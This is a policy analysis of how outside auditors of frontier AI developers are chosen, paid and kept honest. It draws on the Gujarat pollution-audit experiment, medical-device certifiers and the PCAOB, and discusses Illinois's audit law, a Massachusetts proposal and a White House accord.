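By this reasoning, governments should be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could do most black-box tests and examine security and management, under public oversight. For the biological claim, officials might test the unfiltered model themselves, because both the questions and the answers could be dangerous. A private auditor might check whether staff had followed the release procedure.

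The evidence for this division is suggestive at best. Stein and colleagues studied how existing regimes work but did not measure whether they work well. They assumed that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the risks. Aviation is their example of strong public involvement, but Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a failure of excessive self-certification and deference to the company. Officials can have a role at every stage and still rely too much on the manufacturer.

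Staffing is a more immediate obstacle. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for auditing. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could afford only a fraction of that number on its reported budget. As a result, some of the deepest access in 2026 has gone to private organisations, which is almost the reverse of what the paper recommends.

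There are few private evaluators too, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found participation concentrated among a few developers. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI each have evaluators working inside the company, but METR is in both programmes, which together involve only four organisations. Governments are at least cooperating on methods. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the EU formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published a guide to good evaluation practice and calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

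### Standards for the evaluators

More evaluators would help only if their work is good. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that effective assessment depends on eight conditions. It warns that a badly designed system could leave out the most important risks or protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

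Even good rules could require audits that nobody yet knows how to do well. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology says it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most, and nobody can foresee every way people will use a general-purpose model.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence in a standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their report so readers can see the basis for a claim of independence.

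*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows that the checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but not whether they used to or are about to. One member of the METR team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR mentioned the talks in its disclosures, but could still accurately answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. In another METR report, which covered OpenAI among others, the checklist did not mention that a contributor had recently left OpenAI. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

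The rule against control by the developer also does not expressly cover control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the assessment because of it. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding. Some movement between evaluators and developers is hard to avoid in a field this small, which makes a question about recent and prospective jobs more useful. The question would add only a line or two to a document of about 19 pages.

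Even a better checklist would miss some of the pressure on evaluators. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, and as Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 has no remedy for that.

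## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator that a developer hires may lose the next contract by being strict. It can be lenient without lying, by choosing easier tests, ending testing a week early, or calling an alarming result inconclusive. Working for free removes only part of the pressure. Anthropic did not pay METR to assess Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic decides whether METR gets access to the next model.

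### When honesty pays

A simple condition describes when honest reporting is in an evaluator's financial interest:

p × L > B

Here p is the chance that someone catches a false report, L is what the evaluator loses if caught, and B is what it gains by being lenient. Suppose a favourable report would bring an evaluator $2 million in repeat business, and getting caught would cost it $10 million in fines and lost clients. The evaluator is better off being honest only if p is above 2/10, or 20 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, leniency would gain it $2 million and lose it an average of $1 million.

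An evaluator can't lose more than it has, so L has a ceiling. If a small firm's assets and future profits are worth $4 million, p has to exceed 50 per cent, however large the legal fine is.

Checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn an honest report with probability f, honest developers face an expected loss too, and the condition becomes (p − f) × L > B. With f at 5 per cent, p in the first example has to exceed 25 per cent. Such errors are a bigger problem for AI than for pollution or company accounts, because two careful teams can get quite different results from the same model.

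### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to file a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment hired and paid private firms to audit them. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator.

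The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, since plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000.

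*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The test covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

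Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool they had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

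Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
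| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| Audit readings for airborne particles at 75 to 100 per cent of the limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. The auditors had mostly invented figures just below the limit, to make plants look compliant but not too good. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

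Some audit firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from better firms joining the experiment. The result also counts against some psychologists' view that auditors close to a client can't be impartial, whatever their incentives.

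About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

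This pattern matches how the regulator punished plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Truthful reports changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely. An AI regulator that receives honest evaluations but can't act on them should expect much less change in developers' behaviour.

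Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They also give reasons to think the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency is worth money even with back-checks. If nobody checks the work, auditors can take a higher fee and keep inventing figures. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

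The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that software now assigns auditors across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. The plants pay the auditors a fixed price.

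### Random checks and targeted checks

The same researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat at about the same time, on the government's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate for some plants and had the regulator choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits that officials chose themselves.

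The regulator had been concentrating its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of all plants got less than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one, even though the officials had poor information about pollution.

These results are compatible with the audit experiment because choosing auditors at random stops a plant from picking a friendly one, while choosing plants at random ignores what inspectors already know about who is likely to be breaking the rules. A regulator with enough staff for 20 checks of AI developers a year might use 15 on companies with recent incidents, whistleblower complaints or odd results, and choose the other five at random. The random checks would show how common false reports are and stop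 any company from assuming it won't be checked.

But officials' judgement is only useful if they have information to base it on. Gujarat's inspectors had visited many of the plants before, whereas California's emergency office can't inspect developers, so its suspicions would be less well informed. Discretion also makes it easier to spare a company with political connections, which is another reason to keep some checks random.

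### What happened when device makers chose their own certifiers

European manufacturers of medical devices choose and pay their certifiers, much as Gujarat's plants did. EU member states designate private organisations called *notified bodies* to certify all but the lowest-risk devices. A certificate from any of them is valid throughout the EU, so a company that finds one body too strict can try another. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with the same faults as a recalled model, and found a notified body prepared to approve it.

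The best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it gave notice each time and staff hid the evidence beforehand. In that period it did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, although comparing silicone purchases with implant sales could have exposed the fraud. French officials discovered it in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had the implants.

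PIP's founder went to prison, but TÜV Rheinland's responsibility was harder to settle. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has always said, correctly, that PIP deceived it. The case is therefore weak evidence that paying clients corrupt their certifiers, but much stronger evidence that a checker who announces visits and looks only at what the client offers will miss a deliberate fraud.

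The EU's response dealt mainly with inspection. Its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years, along with tests of samples. A lead auditor may generally work on the same manufacturer for only three years in a row. National authorities and the European Commission jointly examine the notified bodies, and a manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same certificate. But manufacturers still choose and pay the body. The stricter rules also left too few notified bodies to recertify existing devices on time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

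Since the late 1990s, the FDA has used accredited private reviewers, mainly for low- and moderate-risk medical devices that resemble products already on the market. The manufacturer picks a reviewer from the FDA's list and negotiates the fee. The reviewer makes a recommendation, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide.

Only a small minority of eligible companies have used the programme. For years the FDA routinely repeated much of the private reviewers' work, which protected patients but removed most of the benefit of outsourcing. In 2017 it agreed with the industry to stop the routine repeats and to publish results for individual reviewers, such as their average time to clearance and how often the FDA had to pause a review because information was missing. These figures can help identify a slow or careless reviewer, but they can't show whether the devices that reviewer approved later harmed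 more patients.

A related programme lets device makers hire accredited organisations to inspect their factories, but it produced only a handful of inspections in its first few years. Companies had little reason to pay for an inspection that might go badly, and AI developers could avoid voluntary audits for the same reason.

### An inspector for the auditors

Financial auditors have had a conflict of interest for much longer. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, to supervise the auditors of public companies.

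The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies.

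The PCAOB raises p and L in the condition for honest reporting but does little about B, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress barred audit firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and required the lead partner to step aside after five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

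The inspectors still judged that 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for risky ones. Evidence also suggests that inspection helps. In 2016, when some countries still kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its controls.

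Inspectors have career incentives too. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees, including some who had moved or hoped to move to the accounting firm KPMG, gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. An AI evaluator that knew which of its tests a back-checker would repeat could likewise improve its records of those tests beforehand.

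Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI auditing, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House's AI accord. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question also applies to her own firm.

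### Licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would give much of the work of checking developers to *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs. In this model the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, which compete to check whether developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets*, which has a co-author at Anthropic. Developers would have to buy oversight from a private regulator, but could choose which one. Competition is supposed to produce better and more up-to-date tests than a government agency could, at a lower cost.

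Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a pilot programme, and Virginia has ordered a study of the approach. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. A California bill, SB 813, failed. Most of these measures offer legal benefits to certified companies.

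AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that the IVO model is seriously flawed because developers would typically choose and pay their IVO, which would lead IVOs to compete partly by being lenient. The article compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could shop around for a favourable rating, which pressured every agency to relax its standards.

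Duflo and colleagues cite evidence for that comparison from research on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the issuers of securities and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Gujarat's regulator could already revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but under the old system auditors still falsely cleared 29 per cent of readings. Supporters of IVOs can point to the same power as a safeguard against leniency, but a large L deters very little when p is close to zero. An IVO law would need a budget for repeating part of the IVOs' work, as well as a licensing procedure.

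Some clients want a strict evaluator. A hospital buying an AI system might pay more for one with a demanding certificate, because it would suffer if the system failed. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. This probably works best when the buyer bears the harm, but if a model helps someone attack a city, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers.

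In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), accepts part of the criticism. It thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it wants evaluators to have protections against conflicts of interest. According to Fathom, Anthropic supports pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator, while OpenAI would have developers hire their own auditors. OpenAI's approach would leave the incentive problem largely unchanged.

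### Insurers as judges of risk

The alternative in AI Frontiers is to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety, or hire someone to do it, and would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk.

If an accident would cost $1 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a fair annual premium, ignoring overheads, is $20 million. An insurer that trusts a lenient report and puts the chance at 1 per cent will charge $10 million and lose an average of $10 million a year. The insurer therefore has a good reason to want an accurate report, which a developer paying for its own certificate may not have.

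But the insurer might not notice its mistake for a long time. With a 2 per cent annual risk, there is about a 90 per cent chance of five years without a claim, and in that time the cheap insurer would win customers from the careful ones. An insurer also can't lose more than its capital. If an accident causes $50 billion of damage and the insurer has $1 billion, the insurer pays only 2 per cent of the cost. For the most severe risks, an insurer may have nearly as little reason to be strict as a developer's own auditor.

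Insurers also seem reluctant to take this job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policies that exclude AI risks, and says insurers lack the loss data they need to set prices. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed IVOs and preparations for a federal backstop. The backstop would resemble the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents, in which reactor operators carry private insurance and then share larger losses.

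An insurer needs someone to tell it which developers are careful. According to an opinion article supporting the FRONTIER Act (Fortune, 2026), there is no independent way to distinguish AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. Compulsory insurance would therefore give evaluators a new customer but would not replace them. The insurer would also have no particular reason to publish what it learned.

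Other proposals try to find more money or better information:

- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence. The money would definitely be there, but only up to the size of the bond.
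- **Mutual insurance.** Developers share liability and insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give each company a reason to monitor its rivals, which have the expertise to understand its models. They might also agree to go easy on one another.
- **Government indemnity.** Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which the government covers large developers and charges them according to their risk. The government would deal with the developers directly, without insurers in between. It would still need honest evaluators to set the price.

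Trout also points out that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards. An insurer would have no financial reason to assess that risk honestly, because it would never have to settle a claim. Even for smaller losses, an insurer can protect its profits by fighting claims in court instead of making AI safer. A blog post for the Institute for Law and AI, by someone who works for an AI insurer, raises this worry. Insurance looks most useful for harms that are common enough to price, such as data leaks or faulty business software.

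### Which arrangements would suit AI

| Arrangement | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the evaluator | The developer can't reward leniency with another contract | There are few qualified evaluators, and the regulator could play favourites |
| All developers pay a levy into a common fund | The evaluator's fee doesn't depend on one company's goodwill | Developers may still choose the evaluator or restrict its access |
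| An insurer pays | The payer loses money if the evaluator misses a risk | The insurer can't bear the largest losses |
| Staff must wait before changing sides | A job offer is a weaker reward for leniency | The evaluator still wants the next contract |

For catastrophic risks, assigning evaluators to developers and funding them through a levy looks like the best starting point, because the insurer's incentive is weakest there. The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment with payment from a central pool. It did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the study, but a levy could fill a similar pool for AI. The levy would be affordable. Suppose ten developers each had one audit a year at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, for $1 million. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $200,000 per audit, bringing the total to $12 million. For a company with revenue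 of $20 billion, its $1.2 million share would be 0.006 per cent of revenue. Real audits could cost several times as much, but the levy would still be affordable.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators, because developers currently evaluate themselves or select their own vendors. The organisation could start with voluntary contributions. But if developers could stop contributing after a bad report, the fund would face the same pressure as a single evaluator does now, so the payments should eventually be compulsory.

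Assigning evaluators in AI is harder than assigning auditors in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms. The four organisations with evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI have different specialities. A regulator might find only two teams able to investigate whether a model sabotages research, and one of them might have a financial tie to a competitor. The regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of risk and have software pick from it at random, which would also make political favouritism harder. Random selection would become more meaningful as more evaluators joined the list.

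The assignment should also last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complicated audits, where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client. An evaluator with a fixed three-year term could get to know a developer's systems, and the developer couldn't dismiss the evaluator after the first critical report.

Cooling-off periods address the incentives of individual staff. A job at a developer that pays $500,000 a year more than an evaluator's salary is worth an extra $2 million over four years, as much as the repeat business in the first example. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions between evaluators and developers. In a field this small, a long ban could drive away the people evaluators most need, because many of them learned their skills at the developers. A year seems reasonable for someone who led an assessment of the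 company that wants to hire them, while junior staff might only need to disclose the offer and stop assessing that company.

Back-checks would need the most adaptation. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, and it can repeat some AI tests if the developer keeps the exact version of the model. If an evaluator runs 200 tests and falsifies ten of the results, a team that repeats 40 tests chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten.

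Repeating the tests would not reveal that they were too easy, and setting easy tests is probably the more tempting way to please a developer. To find out, the second team would have to design its own tests for some of the developer's claims. If it got dangerous answers that the first team had missed, the first team might have been lenient, or the second might have had a better idea. A regulator should therefore penalize evaluators only for missing weaknesses that a competent team would have found with the same time and access. Otherwise f would rise along with p, and honest evaluators would have good reason to avoid the work.

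## What leads developers to accept outside evaluation

Better ways of choosing and paying evaluators make no difference if developers can turn every evaluator away. Medical device makers largely ignored the FDA's offer to let private inspectors check their factories, and AI developers could ignore similar offers. Governments have tried to prevent this by making audits compulsory, by offering audited companies an advantage in court and by asking companies to promise to accept audits. They could also refuse to buy from unaudited companies. However, a developer could satisfy any of these measures with a shallow audit.

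| Means | What the developer gains or risks | How a shallow audit could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A fine if it skips the audit | The developer sets itself easy rules, and the auditor confirms that it followed them |
| Legal advantage | A stronger defence if someone sues | The developer goes to the most lenient body that can issue the certificate |
| Voluntary promise | Goodwill, and perhaps a better chance of avoiding a binding law | The developer hires an auditor and shows it very little |
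| Government purchasing | Public contracts | The auditor examines the version sold to the government and no other |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

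The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds for its heaviest duties. From 1 January 2028, these companies must each hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days before the duty applies.

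The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the act on frontier frameworks. The developer must have published a framework and followed it, issued the required report with each new model, and sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use. The same part of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who notices that a published summary misleads by leaving out a failed test should report it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to enforce its rules.

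Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The act does not mention access to the models. An auditor might argue that it has to run a model to check a published result, and the developer might reply that the logs are enough.

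The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The rule prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. Like the AEF-1 standard, the rule does not bar auditors with ties to a developer's competitor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Illinois officials may therefore see no more of an audit than the public does, whereas the FDA sees far more of a drug company's evidence than the public does. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General might be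 able to get it through a lawsuit.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and breaking the framework are both violations, so an honest auditor could give the Attorney General evidence against its own client. But the act sets no penalty for an auditor that files a false report, and it doesn't provide for anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work. The earlier condition for honest reporting was p × L > B. Illinois is creating a market in which auditors can gain from leniency (B), but it does little to raise their chance of getting caught (p) or what they would lose if they were (L). The lead auditor must at least sign the report, which puts one person's reputation at stake.

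### Following a weak rule

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to ask each new model 50 questions about pathogens and to release the model if it gives fewer than ten useful answers. The auditor checks the records, finds that the developer asked all 50 questions and got eight useful answers, and accurately reports full compliance. But nobody asked the auditor whether ten was a sensible limit, and eight useful answers could be enough to help someone build a weapon.

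An audit of this kind can establish that a company kept its promises, but not that the promises were adequate. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. The comparison is too generous, because a car inspector applies the state's safety requirements, while each developer in Illinois writes most of the requirements it is audited against.

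Some existing promises are too vague to audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input", a promise no auditor could find it had broken. Penalties for breaking a framework give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as under SB 53. Josephine Schwab describes the same problem in New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Adding a yearly audit makes specific promises even riskier for the company that makes them.

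Schwab also wants assessors to repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether its framework suits the risks. She admits that judging the framework is the hardest of these, because no authoritative standard exists, but thinks legislators should require it anyway and let a regulator work out the criteria. The NYU centre defends the narrower Illinois audit for now because experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, though it wants other states to set standards for the frameworks themselves.

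A narrow audit can still catch serious lapses. If a company committed in its framework to filtering all traffic, a compliance auditor who sampled widely enough could find a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic without judging how good the filters were.

### What New York dropped and Massachusetts might add

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York's RAISE Act at one stage included an audit requirement like the Illinois one, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Developers must now only describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. As Schwab points out, a company can fully satisfy that requirement whether its evaluators are rigorous or perfunctory.

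The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Both companies already publish frameworks and allow outside evaluation, so they probably have to change less than some competitors to comply with the act.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about Massachusetts, where the state Senate passed a much stricter provision in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill. It would require independent evaluations of frontier models at least every 120 days and an annual compliance audit. Anthropic called it the country's "clearest and strongest" AI legislation, while OpenAI wants states to follow Illinois. Fowler said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking a car's engine apart and putting it back together.

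Under the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the bill, a developer would publish a risk report every 180 days with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. An outside evaluator would then make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk and state whether it disagreed with the developer's. The evaluator would also judge the developer's methods and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

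| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework and the act? | How dangerous are the models, and is the developer's risk report sound? |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Access to models | Not mentioned | The developer's most capable frontier models |
| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator |
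| Independence | No financial interest in each other | No financial, operational or management dependence, certified to the Attorney General |

The amendment also addresses some problems that arise when developers pay their own evaluators. The Attorney General would write standards for evaluators, look into licensing them, and could publish ratings of their work. The state would provide or arrange pooled funding if the legislature supplied the money. Until other funding existed, developers could pay evaluators directly at market rates.

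A developer could still get a shallow evaluation by hiring a team that runs the same few tests three times a year. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days) and covered one question. An evaluator working at that depth on every type of catastrophic risk would struggle to finish within the 120-day interval, which could push evaluators towards routine checks. The amendment would let developers divide the risks among several evaluators, which would help if enough evaluators were available.

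OpenAI argues that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks lawmakers fear. However, the amendment bases the timing of evaluations on the calendar and on risk reports, and does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Some delay is still possible, because evaluators would take up the time of staff who prepare releases, and a company might hold back a model to avoid a critical report.

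The provision may never become law. The House version of the bill contains nothing on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). They had not agreed by 3 December. Bills that don't reach the governor by 5 January 2027 expire, and the House majority leader does not expect the legislature to finish all the bills in negotiation, according to *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026).

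### An advantage in court

Connecticut is trying to reward outside evaluation through a pilot programme in which a certificate from a private verifier helps a company defend itself if someone sues over harm. California's failed bill, SB 813, at first proposed a liability shield for certified developers.

Such a reward could be worth far more than an audit costs. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, and a certificate would reduce that to 1 per cent. The certificate is then worth $10 million a year, while a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit might cost $1 million. Most companies would agree to an audit on those terms, even without the threat of a fine.

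A certificate from a lenient verifier would be easier to get than one from a strict verifier, and it would help a developer just as much in court unless judges could tell the two apart. The legal benefit therefore makes developers want the certificate more than the scrutiny, and a larger benefit makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

A certificate that gives developers more protection in a trial would attract more companies but do more damage when it was undeserved. If the certificate is one piece of evidence that the developer took reasonable care, a victim can answer it by showing that the verifier ran only easy tests. If the court must presume that the developer was careful, the victim has to prove otherwise, probably with documents that the developer holds. If the certificate gives full immunity, the victim gets nothing even if the verifier made an obvious mistake.

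US law already gives makers of the highest-risk medical devices strong protection from lawsuits. Since the Supreme Court decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008, FDA approval has blocked many state-law claims that an approved device was unsafe. But the FDA is a public agency that reviews the manufacturer's evidence in detail before approving these devices. The same protection would be much harder to justify for a certificate from a private body that the developer picked.

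Illinois offers no comparable benefit. Its act leaves companies' duties under other laws unchanged, so a clean audit does not excuse a developer that harms someone through negligence. An unfavorable audit could help the victim's case, which gives a cautious developer another reason to keep the promises in its framework vague.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that internal risk reviews would come first, followed by outside auditors and evaluators, and that each company's board would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to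 safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
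- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors would presumably check. An auditor hired that early can point out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later have to judge its own advice, a conflict of interest that accounting rules try to prevent.

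There is a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing an audit. The listed commitments also don't specify who counts as an external auditor, what it may examine, whether it must test models, or who besides the board will see its report. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an accounting firm on 31 December and showing it some policy documents in the spring. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to name evaluators that already work inside them.

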